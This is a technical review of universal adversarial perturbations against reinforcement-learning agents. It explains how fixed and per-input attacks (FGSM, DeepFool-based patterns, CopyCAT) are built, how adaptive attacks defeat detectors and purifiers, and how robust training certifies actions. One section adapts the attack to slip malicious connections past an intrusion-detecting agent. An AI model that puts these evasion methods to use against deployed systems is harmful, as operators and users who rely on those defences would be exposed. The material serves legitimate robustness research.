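# Universal adversarial perturbations against reinforcement-learning policies: why per-input defences weaken and how attacks are detected

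## Background: agents, perturbed observations and three kinds of defence

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts it to make the total reward as large as possible. The result is a policy, a function that maps observations to actions. In most current work the policy is a neural network, and a very small, carefully chosen change to a neural network's input can produce a large change in its output. For example, a barely visible pattern over the screen can make an agent lose a video game it would otherwise have won.

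An attacker can compute a new pattern for every input, or prepare one pattern in advance and add it to all of them. Several defences that work against the first method do worse against the second, which seems odd because the second gives the attacker less freedom.

### An agent that plays Pong

Much of the research uses Atari 2600 games, and Pong, one of the simplest, recurs throughout. The agent and the computer each control a paddle and hit a ball back and forth. A miss gives the other side a point, and the first to 21 wins. The agent's return, its total reward over one game, is its points minus its opponent's, so it ranges from -21 (lost every point) to 21 (won every point).

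*The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) introduced the usual software for running these games, which produces 60 frames a second. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) turned each frame grey, shrank it, cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels and gave the network the last four frames together. One frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches frame stacking because several frames give an approximate velocity.

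A single frame is an observation, and the stack of four is the state, the policy's full input. A state is a list of 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 pixel values, each between 0 and 1. In the set-up that *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) describes, the agent chooses an action on every fourth frame and repeats it in between. It therefore makes 15 decisions a second, each based on about a quarter of a second of play.

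Many agents choose by means of an action-value function, $Q(s,a)$. This is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and plays as well as possible from then on:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t' \ge t} \gamma^{t'-t} r_{t'} \,\middle|\, s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \pi\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_{t'}$ is the reward at step $t'$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Published results normally give the undiscounted score. The agent takes whichever action has the highest value, so an attacker need only raise the value of one wrong action above that of the right one to make it err.

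Three training algorithms recur in the experiments. DQN, or deep Q-network, trains a network to estimate $Q$ and takes the action with the highest estimate. A2C, or advantage actor-critic, trains the policy directly and uses a second estimate, the critic, to measure whether each action turned out better than expected. PPO, or proximal policy optimization, also trains the policy directly, but keeps each new version close to the last. Huang, Kanervisto and colleagues (2022) showed in *A2C is a special case of PPO* that A2C and PPO produce exactly the same model when their other settings match. Testing an attack on both therefore does not amount to two independent tests.

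### Perturbations: one per input, or one for all

An adversarial perturbation is a list of numbers $r$, as long as the input, that an attacker adds to the input to make the policy act badly. The policy then responds to $s + r$ instead of $s$. Most work limits the size of $r$ by its $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single value:

$$\|r\|_\infty = \max_i |r_i| \le \epsilon$$

The attacker may change every pixel by at most $\epsilon$. On a screen with 256 grey levels, $\epsilon = 0.01$ is about two and a half levels.

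The standard way to compute such a perturbation for one particular input is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), a study of image classifiers:

$$r = \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_s J(\theta, s, y)\right)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's weights and $y$ the action the policy prefers in state $s$. The loss $J$ grows as the network's output moves away from that action. The gradient $\nabla_s J$ gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss. FGSM moves every pixel the full distance $\epsilon$ in that direction, regardless of the gradient's magnitude.

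The method works because small effects add up. Suppose the output were a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights $w_i$. The worst perturbation within the bound would change it by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. If the weights averaged 0.01 in absolute value and $\epsilon$ were 0.01, a typical pixel would shift the output by 0.0001, but all 28,224 together would shift it by about 2.8. Real networks are not linear, but over short distances they are often close enough to linear for the method to work.

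In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied FGSM, an attack on classifiers, to game-playing agents. DQN needed an extra step because it picks a single action, so a tiny change to the input usually leaves that action unchanged and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. For the attack only, they converted the Q-values into probabilities, which have a useful gradient. In many of their tests, perturbations bounded by 0.001 cut the agent's score by half or more. That bound is less than one grey level, so an ordinary 8-bit copy of the altered frame would match the original. Only an attacker who can change the scaled values inside the system, rather than the picture on the screen, could make such a small change.

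FGSM is quick but weak. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind, pulls the result back inside the bound after each one, and usually does more harm. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise researchers never to test a defence with FGSM alone, because many defences block it almost perfectly but stop few other attacks.

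A universal perturbation is a single $r$ that the attacker computes in advance from recorded play and adds unchanged to every state $s_t$. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul and Marchal, 2021) uses two versions for agents that stack frames. One has a separate layer for each of the four positions in the stack, and the other repeats the same layer in all four. Against an undefended DQN agent in Pong, at a bound of 0.01, the first version lowered the average return from 21 to -21 and the second lowered it to -19.8. FGSM also lowered it to -21.

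So the fixed version does almost as much damage and is easier to deliver. An FGSM perturbation depends on the whole stack of frames. By the time the attacker has computed it, the earlier frames are already in the agent's memory, and the attacker has to overwrite them there. A fixed pattern can be added to each frame as it arrives. Speed also matters more than it does with image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) points out that a classifier is no more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. In a game running at 60 frames a second, a ten-second attack would be too late, but a fixed pattern needs no further computation during play.

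### What the attacker can do and know

A claim that a defence works means little unless it specifies the attacker. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They argue that without one, no experiment could prove the claim wrong.

The attacker changes only what the agent observes. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalises this as an adversary $\nu$ that replaces the true state $s$ with some $\nu(s)$ from an allowed set $B(s)$, for instance all states within $\epsilon$ of $s$. The policy chooses its action based on $\nu(s)$, but the environment transitions from $s$. In Pong, the ball follows its real course and the score is counted correctly, but the paddle moves to the wrong place. The paper's own example is a car that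 drives into a wall because its position reading is false.

Unlike a classifier that mislabels a photograph, an agent that makes a mistake also changes the inputs it receives next. A paddle left out of position, for example, leads to states the agent would not otherwise have reached, and the attack continues there.

Attackers can also target the environment, the reward, the actions and the model itself, sometimes during training. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys these attacks, which defences against false observations do not generally address.

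Most of the experiments are white-box, meaning that the attacker has the network's weights. Tekgul and Marchal also let the attacker read the agent's memory, but not write to it or rewind the game. These assumptions favour the attacker, but keeping the weights secret gives only limited protection. When Huang and colleagues computed perturbations on one policy and used them against a separately trained one, the attacks were less effective but still cut the score significantly in most games.

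The $\ell_\infty$ bound is the more artificial part. Carlini and colleagues concede that it fits real threats badly, but defend it by arguing that a system that fails under such a tight limit will almost certainly fail under looser ones. The bound also matters when judging a defence. If its designers claimed robustness up to one value of $\epsilon$, a failure at a larger value shows that the defence has limited use but does not disprove their claim.

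### Detectors, purifiers and robust training

A detector is a test that raises an alarm when the inputs or the agent's behaviour suggest an attack. It succeeds if it raises alarms only during attacks and does not miss any. Detection does not improve the agent's play, so an agent with a perfect detector can still lose a game of Pong 21 to 0. Someone must also decide what should happen after an alarm. Stopping a game of Pong avoids a recorded loss but gives up the chance to win, and an agent steering a vehicle may have no safe way to stop.

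A purifier is meant to remove the perturbation before the input reaches the policy. It is naturally judged by whether the policy then chooses the action it would have chosen from the clean state. A cleaned frame can look nearly perfect and still fail this test, because the few faint differences that remain may be the ones that change the action.

Robust training changes the policy rather than the input, so that the policy's actions vary little under any perturbation within a chosen bound. Evaluations compare the robust agent's return under attack with an ordinary agent's return without an attack. They must also measure the robust agent's return without an attack, since a policy that resists perturbations may play worse when there are none.

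Some systems do two of these jobs, for example by raising an alarm and then substituting a predicted action. Even then, a good result on one of the three measures does not imply a good result on the others. In Pong, most paddle movements do not affect the score while the ball is travelling away, so an agent could choose "wrong" actions in many of those states and keep its full score. It could also choose correctly in 95% of states and lose every point, if the other 5% are the moments when the ball arrives. A high rate of restored actions is therefore weak evidence about return, and a high detection rate is no evidence about it.

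### How to read a detection rate

A detector's precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, and its recall is the share of attacks that raise an alarm. The true positive rate is the share of attacked inputs that the detector flags, which equals recall when both count the same units. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it wrongly flags. Most detectors compute a score and compare it with a threshold, so a designer can adjust the threshold to catch more attacks by accepting more false alarms. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting this whole trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve instead of reporting a single point on it.

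A 1% false positive rate would be tolerable per game but not per state. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* limits an episode to at most 27,000 decisions, or half an hour of play. In a full-length episode, a detector that judges each state separately with a 1% false positive rate would raise 270 false alarms, roughly one every seven seconds.

Precision also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a detector catches every attacked game and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. In a test with 100 games of each kind, it raises 100 correct alarms and 1 false one, so its precision is 99%. If only 10 games in 1,000 are under attack, the same detector raises 10 correct alarms and about 10 false ones, and its precision falls to about 50%.

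### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the perturbation to get past it. Carlini and colleagues think defences should be judged against such attacks, because attacks that predate a defence were not designed to defeat it. In their view, a defence must also withstand older attacks, but doing so is very weak evidence that it works.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen of the published image-classifier defences they tested, including detectors and purifiers. Nearly all of the original papers had already tried an adaptive attack, but not a strong enough one. The successful attacks used known techniques. If a purifier has no usable gradient, the attacker runs it as normal but computes the gradient as though it returned its input unchanged, which is roughly true of anything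 that removes faint noise. Against a detector, the attacker can craft a perturbed input that produces nearly the same activity inside the network as a clean input of another class, which leaves the detector little to find. Models remain vulnerable. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, fooled commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with plain PGD, and describe more than a decade in which adaptive attacks kept breaking new defences.

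If a defence fails against a fixed perturbation $r$ that an attacker computed without considering the defence, it would also fail against an attacker who did consider it, since that attacker could do at least as much damage. Success against the same perturbation does not show that the defence would work against the better-informed attacker.

An attacker who can choose a new $r$ for every state can also use the same one each time, so within a given bound the best fixed perturbation cannot do more harm than the best per-input attack. A defence that stops FGSM but fails against a fixed pattern of the same size must therefore depend on something besides size. It might rely on the perturbation changing from frame to frame, on some clean frames remaining in the agent's memory, or on the particular traces that a one-step gradient attack leaves. To evaluate a detector, purifier or robustly trained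 policy, we need to know which of its assumptions a fixed perturbation breaks.

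## How a universal perturbation for a policy is made

Universal perturbations were first developed for image classifiers. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) searched for a single faint pattern that would change a network's label for most photographs, and found one for each of the six networks they tried. The main attacks on policies reuse their algorithm, replacing photographs with recorded states and labels with the agent's preferred actions.

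### Building the pattern

The attacker starts with sample inputs $x_1, \dots, x_m$, a bound $\epsilon$ and a target fooling rate, which is the share of samples whose label has to change. The pattern $r$ is zero at first. The algorithm takes the samples in turn and checks whether the network $\hat{k}$ already gives $x_i + r$ a different label from $x_i$. If it does, the algorithm moves on. If not, it computes the smallest extra change that would alter the label:

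$$\Delta r_i = \arg\min_{u} \|u\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{k}(x_i + r + u) \neq \hat{k}(x_i)$$

Here $\|u\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of $u$. The algorithm adds $\Delta r_i$ to $r$ and brings the sum back inside the bound. With an $\ell_\infty$ bound, it does this by clipping, which sets any value above $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$ and any value below $-\epsilon$ to $-\epsilon$. After going through all the samples, it measures the fooling rate and stops if the rate meets the target. Otherwise it starts another pass. A single pass may not be enough because a correction for one sample can spoil the effect on an earlier one. The final pattern meets the target within the bound, but there may well be smaller or more harmful ones.

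To find each correction, the algorithm uses an earlier method called DeepFool, which treats the network as linear near the current input. Suppose an agent prefers action $a$ in the perturbed state $s + r$, and $b$ is the rival action that would take the smallest change to bring about. DeepFool's step is

$$u = \frac{Q(s+r,a) - Q(s+r,b)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w, \qquad w = \nabla_s Q(s+r,b) - \nabla_s Q(s+r,a)$$

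The vector $w$ is the direction in which the gap between $a$ and $b$ closes fastest, and the fraction makes the step just long enough to close it. Because the network is not linear, DeepFool keeps recomputing and applying the step until the action changes. Suppose the gap is 0.5 and $w$ has length 10. The step then has length 0.05, and if it were spread evenly over the 28,224 pixels of an Atari state, each pixel would change by 0.0003. A bound of 0.01 leaves room for the corrections that many different states need.

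With changes limited to 10 on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, the method changed the labels of between 78% and 94% of 50,000 photographs that were not used to compute the pattern. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues normally computed the pattern from 10,000 images, but 500 were enough to fool the network GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images. Those 500 images covered at most half of the dataset's 1,000 classes.

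A defender also has no single pattern to look for. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the samples and ran the algorithm again, they got patterns pointing in almost unrelated directions. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) surveys later methods that train a second network to produce many universal perturbations, and others that need no sample images.

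### Why one direction works on so many inputs

The smallest change that alters an input's label points toward the nearest decision boundary, the surface where the network switches from one label to another. These directions appear to be related across images, because otherwise a single pattern would do little better than random noise. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that noise would need a length of about 20,000 to change the label of a typical photograph, while their pattern changed the labels of most photographs with a length of 2,000.

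They then computed the smallest label-changing perturbation for each of many images, scaled these perturbations to the same length, and found that a small set of directions accounted for most of them. A random vector of length 2,000 built from the top 100 directions changed the label of 38% of new images, compared with 10% for an unrestricted random vector and 85% for the algorithm's perturbation. So much of a universal perturbation's strength comes from directions that many images share, and the rest comes from choosing well among them.

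Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, found something similar in game-playing agents with an even simpler procedure. Korkmaz took one state from one episode, computed a perturbation for that state alone, and added it to every state of a different episode. The perturbation was small enough that random noise of the same size barely affected the score. The paper reports impact on a scale where 0 is the agent's normal score and 1 is the score it would get by always choosing the worst action. In Pong, the perturbation had an impact of 1.0, compared with 0.045 for the noise.

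Perturbations computed in a different game also worked on the Pong agent, with an impact of about 0.95. Transfer was less reliable in other games. In Crazy Climber, a perturbation from another game had an impact of 0.99 when Korkmaz computed it by one standard method and 0.04 by another. Korkmaz attributes the transfer to "non-robust features" in the games, which are details that help an agent choose well during training but that an imperceptible change can imitate or erase. This explanation is less certain than the measurements, because the agents also had similar networks, which might be sensitive to the same patterns in any game. Some of the perturbations even worked on agents trained to be robust.

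The best fixed perturbation cannot do more harm than the best per-input attack, but it can do more harm than a weaker per-input attack. In Korkmaz's results for the game James Bond, a new perturbation for every state had an impact of 0.10, while one fixed perturbation had an impact of 0.61. The per-state perturbations were not the best possible, because they only had to change each action, regardless of the effect on the score. They also pushed the agent towards different actions in different states, and repeating one mistake can do more harm than making the same number of varied mistakes. The fixed perturbation kept pushing the agent towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough to clear obstacles. In Crazy Climber, 71% of the actions that changed under the fixed perturbation became one particular action, and the agent got stuck.

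### Adapting the method to stacked frames

Tekgul and Marchal assume an attacker who watches one episode, records every state and copies the agent's network. To discard states where the choice of action hardly matters, the attacker converts each state's action values to probabilities and keeps only the states where these vary more than average. The algorithm then runs on the remaining states until the pattern changes the preferred action in 95% of them or the algorithm reaches a limit on the number of passes.

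Applying this procedure directly to a stack of four frames produces a separate layer for each position, a version Tekgul and Marchal call UAP-S. UAP-O repeats one layer across all four positions, so the attacker averages each DeepFool step over the positions before adding it. This weakens the attack somewhat, because the layer that works best on the newest frame may work less well on the oldest.

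The overwriting that FGSM requires is most troublesome when the newest frame enters the agent's stack and the oldest drops out at each decision. To perturb frames 7 to 10, the attacker has to overwrite frames 7, 8 and 9, which are already stored. The next decision needs a new perturbation for frames 8 to 11, so the attacker has to change three stored frames again. With UAP-O, the whole stack carries the intended perturbation from the fourth frame on.

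UAP-S avoids the overwriting only if the agent fills each state with four new frames, as Tekgul and Marchal describe their agents doing. In a sliding stack, each frame would keep the layer it received as the newest frame while moving to older positions, where UAP-S requires different layers. An attacker would then have to use UAP-O or gain the ability to rewrite the agent's memory.

A cruder method skips DeepFool. Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reasoned that successive states in a game are so alike that a perturbation computed from a few of them should work on those that follow. Their attack, which Tekgul and Marchal abbreviate to OSFW, collects the first $k$ states of an episode, averages their gradients and takes a single FGSM step:

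$$r = \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_{s_i} J(\theta, s_i, y_i)\right)$$

The attack adds this $r$ to every later state in the same episode. The attacker has to compute a new $r$ during play in each episode. Tekgul and Marchal's variant, OSFW(U), computes $r$ once from a recorded episode and reuses it in all later ones.

Averaging gradients works in games partly because the states are similar. Tekgul and Marchal also tried OSFW(U) on a classifier of varied photographs, where it changed at most 30% of the labels. The original algorithm changed 78% on the same type of network at the same bound. Tekgul and Marchal expect OSFW(U) to be less effective against agents in less predictable environments, but they did not test this.

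### One pattern per action

UAP-S, UAP-O and OSFW are meant to make the agent play badly, in whatever way is easiest. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019), in *CopyCAT*, wanted to choose what the agent does. Their attacker computes one pattern, or mask, for each action in the game. The mask $\delta_a$ for action $a$ is the one that makes the agent most likely to choose $a$, averaged over 10,000 recorded frames:

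$$\delta_a = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty < \epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\log \pi\left(a \mid o_t + \delta,\ o_{t-1},\ o_{t-2},\ o_{t-3}\right)\right]$$

Here $o_t$ is the newest frame and the only one that the mask alters. The full method also adjusts the mask's length. During play, the attacker's own policy picks an action based on the current state of the game, and the attacker adds the mask for that action to the incoming frame. The masks themselves don't depend on what the frame shows, but the choice of mask can change from frame to frame, so CopyCAT lies between a fixed perturbation and a per-input one.

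Hussenot and colleagues tested whether they controlled DQN agents by steering them towards the choices of Rainbow, a stronger type of agent, in Space Invaders, HERO and Air Raid. Under complete control, a DQN agent's score should rise to Rainbow's. It did when the bound on the perturbation was about 0.04 or higher, and CopyCAT could determine more than 99% of actions. In one setting, the agent took the attacker's chosen action 85% of the time but never reached Rainbow's score.

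For comparison, the experimenters limited FGSM to the newest frame, as if the attacker could not change frames already in memory. It controlled at most about 75% of the agent's actions in Space Invaders, and it did not raise the score to Rainbow's in any of the three games. Stored frames seem to weaken a per-input attack, but the size of the effect can't be determined from this experiment because CopyCAT optimised its masks over many steps, while FGSM took only one.

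### Damage and delivery time

Tekgul and Marchal attacked DQN, A2C and PPO agents in Pong, Breakout and Freeway. They tried perturbation bounds up to 0.01 and averaged the return over ten episodes. Random noise of the same size made little difference. FGSM, which they gave write access to memory, did the most damage, and UAP-S came second in almost every case. At a bound of 0.004, UAP-S cut the return by more than half for all nine combinations of game and algorithm. UAP-O needed a bound of about 0.006 to be effective. At 0.01, every attack reduced every agent's return to or near its minimum, except for the PPO agent in Freeway.

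The table gives returns for undefended DQN agents at a bound of 0.01, and timings for the Pong agent. Preparation happens before play begins.

| Attack | Return in Pong | Return in Freeway | Preparation | Time needed during play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 34.0 | – | – |
| FGSM | -21.0 | 0.0 | none | 1.3 ms per state |
| OSFW | -20.0 | 2.0 | none | 5.3 s per episode |
| OSFW(U) | -21.0 | 0.5 | 5.3 s | 0.027 ms |
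| UAP-S | -21.0 | 2.1 | 36 s | 0.027 ms |
| UAP-O | -19.8 | 4.0 | 138 s | 0.027 ms |

Frames arrive about 17 ms apart, and the attacker has about 16 ms left after the agent computes its response. OSFW took 5 to 7 seconds with all three kinds of agent in Pong, so the attacker would have to freeze the game or let an average of 102 states pass before the attack began. Its results also varied more between episodes, because the first few states do not always represent the rest.

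FGSM took 1.3 ms against the DQN agent and 2.1 ms against the other two, well within the limit. The fixed patterns were 50 to 80 times faster, but that advantage over FGSM matters little in a game at this speed. FGSM is hard to deliver because the attacker must overwrite stored frames. Time would matter more to an attacker using PGD, a stronger method that takes many gradient steps. On the graphics card used in these experiments, about a dozen steps at 1.3 ms each would use up the interval, although a newer card would allow more.

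The UAP patterns are also fainter than the others at the same bound. FGSM moves almost every pixel by the full $\epsilon$, while the UAP algorithm adds only the necessary corrections, so many pixels stay well below the limit. Two attacks with the same $\epsilon$ can therefore differ considerably in total size, which matters for any detector that responds to the total.

### Robots, world models and network traffic

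Tekgul and Marchal also attacked PPO agents that control two simulated bodies, Walker2d and Humanoid, in the physics simulator MuJoCo. These agents receive one set of body measurements at a time rather than a stack, so UAP-S and UAP-O are the same attack. Their actions are continuous quantities such as joint forces, so the attacker has no list of action values to reorder. Instead, the attacker looks for a pattern that lowers the critic's estimate of how good the state is.

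FGSM did the most damage in Humanoid, but in Walker2d UAP-S lowered the return more than FGSM at bounds of 0.12 and above. As in James Bond, this shows that the per-input attack was weak. Both attacks targeted the critic, and lowering the critic's value estimate for a state does not necessarily change the policy's action. Tekgul and Marchal give this as the reason the attacks needed bounds of about 0.2 to be fully effective, and suggest targeting the policy's actions instead. These bounds are not comparable with those in Atari because the inputs are physical measurements, not pixels.

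More recent agents remember more than four frames. DreamerV3 learns a model of its world and keeps a running summary of what it has seen. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVA*, attacked it with a bound of 24/255, or about 0.09. On a simulated walking task, a universal perturbation lowered the return by 23%, from 952 to 731, while an older attack that computes a new perturbation for each frame lowered it by less than 2%. Wang and colleagues think the running summary averages out perturbations that keep changing, while the effect of a constant one accumulates. Their own attack lowered the return by 26%. It recomputes the perturbation for each frame but searches only 32 directions out of 12,288, all extracted beforehand from recorded play. This is further evidence that a few shared directions cause most of the harm. The damage was still far smaller than in the Atari experiments, even though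 the bound was nine times as large.

The same algorithm works on inputs that are not images. In *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues attacked a DQN agent that reads summaries of network connections and labels each one harmless or malicious. An attacker cannot change the 76 values in a summary freely, because many of them depend on one another. For instance, the average packet size must equal the total size divided by the number of packets. The attack therefore changes only five values that an intruder could control: the number and total size of packets in each direction, and the duration of the connection. It recalculates eight others to match and leaves the rest alone. Otherwise, the algorithm differs from the one for photographs only in using a single FGSM step towards the "harmless" label instead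 of DeepFool.

Before the attack, the agent labelled 99.8% of connections correctly. With a bound of 0.025, on values scaled from 0 to 1, the universal perturbation made the agent miss about 35% of malicious connections, compared with about 20% for FGSM and an iterated version of it. A second universal perturbation was optimised to make the network respond to the perturbed input much as it would to the perturbation alone. It raised the miss rate to about 90% at a bound of 0.03.

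These results are weaker evidence about policies than they appear. Each connection in the data is independent of the next, and the agent's label doesn't affect what it sees afterwards. The experimenters also set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.001, so future rewards counted for almost nothing. The agent is in effect a classifier trained by reinforcement learning, and the experiment cannot show how errors build up over an episode. The comparison with FGSM is also flawed. The miss rate under both per-input attacks stayed at about 20% while the bound grew from 0.005 to 0.025, even though a larger bound permits every perturbation that a smaller one does. Those attacks probably failed to find stronger perturbations within the larger bound, and a better per-input attack could at least have matched the universal one.

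*Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) attacks another intrusion detector trained by reinforcement learning. Its attack keeps the loop over sample inputs and changes only how the attacker computes each correction.

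## What robust training guarantees against a fixed perturbation

Robust training is meant to keep a policy's actions the same under every perturbation within a chosen bound. If it succeeds, it also protects against fixed perturbations within that bound, since they are among those it covers. So when a robustly trained policy fails against a fixed perturbation, either the training did not fully work or the perturbation exceeded the bound.

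### Why sharing a perturbation cannot help the attacker

Let $L(s,r)$ be the loss in state $s$ under perturbation $r$, for instance 1 if the policy picks a wrong action and 0 if it doesn't. For any $r$ within the bound, the loss in each state is at most the largest loss that any allowed perturbation could cause there. Averaging over states preserves this relation, and it holds for every $r$, including the most harmful one. Therefore

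$$\max_{\|r\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbb{E}_s\left[L(s,r)\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_s\left[\max_{\|r\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(s,r)\right]$$

In *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018) prove that, for classifiers, the best fixed perturbation does no more damage than the best per-input attack under the same size limit.

The inequality averages over a fixed collection of inputs. In a game, the perturbation also affects which states the agent reaches, so the comparison has to be between whole returns. The state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), the framework of Zhang and colleagues in which an adversary $\nu$ replaces each state $s$ with some $\nu(s)$ from the allowed set $B(s)$, makes this comparison possible. Their adversary can be any rule that depends only on the current state and does not change over time.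 Adding the same $r$ to every state is such a rule, $\nu_r(s) = s + r$. If $V_{\pi \circ \nu}(s)$ is the expected discounted return from $s$ when $\nu$ alters what policy $\pi$ observes, then

$$\min_{\nu} V_{\pi \circ \nu}(s) \;\le\; V_{\pi \circ \nu_r}(s)$$

A policy that keeps a certain return under the worst adversary keeps at least that return under any fixed perturbation within the same bound.

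In a simple example, an agent has one sensor and two states. The sensor reads 0.495 in state A, where the right action is "down", and 0.505 in state B, where it is "up". The policy chooses "up" whenever the reading is above 0.5. A right action earns one point and moves the agent to the other state, while a wrong one earns nothing and leaves it in the same state. An attacker can shift the reading by up to 0.01, and the discount factor is 0.9.

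| Attack | Wrong actions, averaged over A and B | Return from A | Return from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Fixed, +0.01 in both states | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Per-input, +0.01 in A and -0.01 in B | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The fixed shift causes an error only in state A, but the agent then never leaves A. The agent therefore loses at least 90% of the return, even though the shift changes its action in only half of the states. Even so, the fixed shift never does more harm than the per-input attack.

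### Why a fixed pattern can still beat FGSM

FGSM pushes the policy away from its preferred action in the current state, without considering which action the policy will take instead or what will happen afterwards. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) defines the worst adversary as the one that minimises the expected return over the whole episode. Finding that adversary is also a reinforcement-learning problem, in which the attacker's rewards are the agent's losses.

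An experiment in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) shows how much this short-sightedness can matter. The agents played CartPole, in which an agent moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns one point per step, up to 500. The attacker could raise, lower or leave alone each of two readings, the pole's angle and its angular speed, which gives nine possible shifts. One attack chose, at every step, the shift that led to the action with the lowest estimated value. The other kept a single shift for the whole episode, and the paper reports the result for the most harmful of the nine.

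At a bound of 0.05, the step-by-step attack lowered the average score of five ordinary agents to 403, while the constant shift lowered it to 179. In a smaller test with two of the agents, a constant shift of 0.10 made the pole fall after about 11 steps, while the step-by-step attack did no damage. The step-by-step attack could have repeated the same shift, but probably didn't because an action's estimated value is based on the agent playing well from then on, and a single wrong push is easy to correct. At bounds of 0.025 and 0.20, however, the step-by-step attack did more harm than the constant shift.

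Attacks can also be weak because they rely on the agent's own critic. Zhang and colleagues attacked a PPO agent in Walker2d by searching for perturbed observations to which its critic gave a low value. At a bound of 0.05, this reduced the return only from 4,620 to 4,589. They then trained a new critic for the attack, which estimated the value of each action and was less sensitive to small changes in the action. With this critic, the return fell to 914. The FGSM attack that was weaker than a fixed perturbation in Walker2d had also relied on the agent's own critic.

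### How SA-MDP regularisation works

Zhang and colleagues turned their framework into a training method by proving a limit on how much return an adversary can take away:

$$\max_{s}\left\{V_\pi(s) - V_{\pi \circ \nu^*}(s)\right\} \le \alpha \max_{s}\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{TV}\left(\pi(\cdot|s), \pi(\cdot|\hat{s})\right)$$

$$\alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]\max|R|$$

Here $\nu^*$ is the worst-case adversary and $\max|R|$ is the largest reward in absolute value. $D_{TV}$, the total variation distance, measures how much the action probabilities change, from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete change). A perturbation that can change these probabilities only slightly can therefore reduce the return only slightly.

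The limit is very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between -1 and 1, $\alpha$ is 19,802, although no policy could lose more than 200. The theorem gives a useful guarantee only if the action probabilities move by less than about 1%. A DQN agent always takes its top-valued action, so its distance is either 0 or 1, and the guarantee is useful only if no allowed perturbation changes any action.

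Training for DQN aims at exactly that. Let $a^*$ be the action that the network prefers in the clean state $s$. Its lead over the best rival action $b$ in a perturbed state $\hat{s}$ is

$$g(s, \hat{s}) = Q_\theta(\hat{s}, a^*) - \max_{b \neq a^*} Q_\theta(\hat{s}, b)$$

Training adds a penalty to the usual loss, which falls as the smallest lead grows:

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = -\sum_s \min\left\{c,\; \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} g(s, \hat{s})\right\}$$

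The penalty reaches its minimum when the lead is at least a small margin $c$ throughout the neighbourhood $B(s)$. Training has to estimate the worst $\hat{s}$ in that neighbourhood, using either PGD or convex relaxation. PGD searches for the worst $\hat{s}$ but may miss it. Convex relaxation replaces the network's non-linear parts with simpler bounds to calculate a limit that no perturbation in the neighbourhood can exceed.

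Convex relaxation can also certify an action, which means proving that no perturbation within the bound would change it. For agents trained this way at a bound of 1/255, or about 0.004, Zhang and colleagues certified every action in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. An agent trained with PGD also kept its full score of 21 in Pong under a ten-step PGD attack, but the researchers could certify none of its actions. An agent trained on data that mixed in attacked frames did much worse, scoring 10.1 in Pong without an attack and -21 with one.

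A certificate covers fixed perturbations automatically. If every action in a game of Pong is certified for perturbations up to 1/255, an attack within that bound cannot change the agent's actions, so it cannot lead the agent into unfamiliar states.

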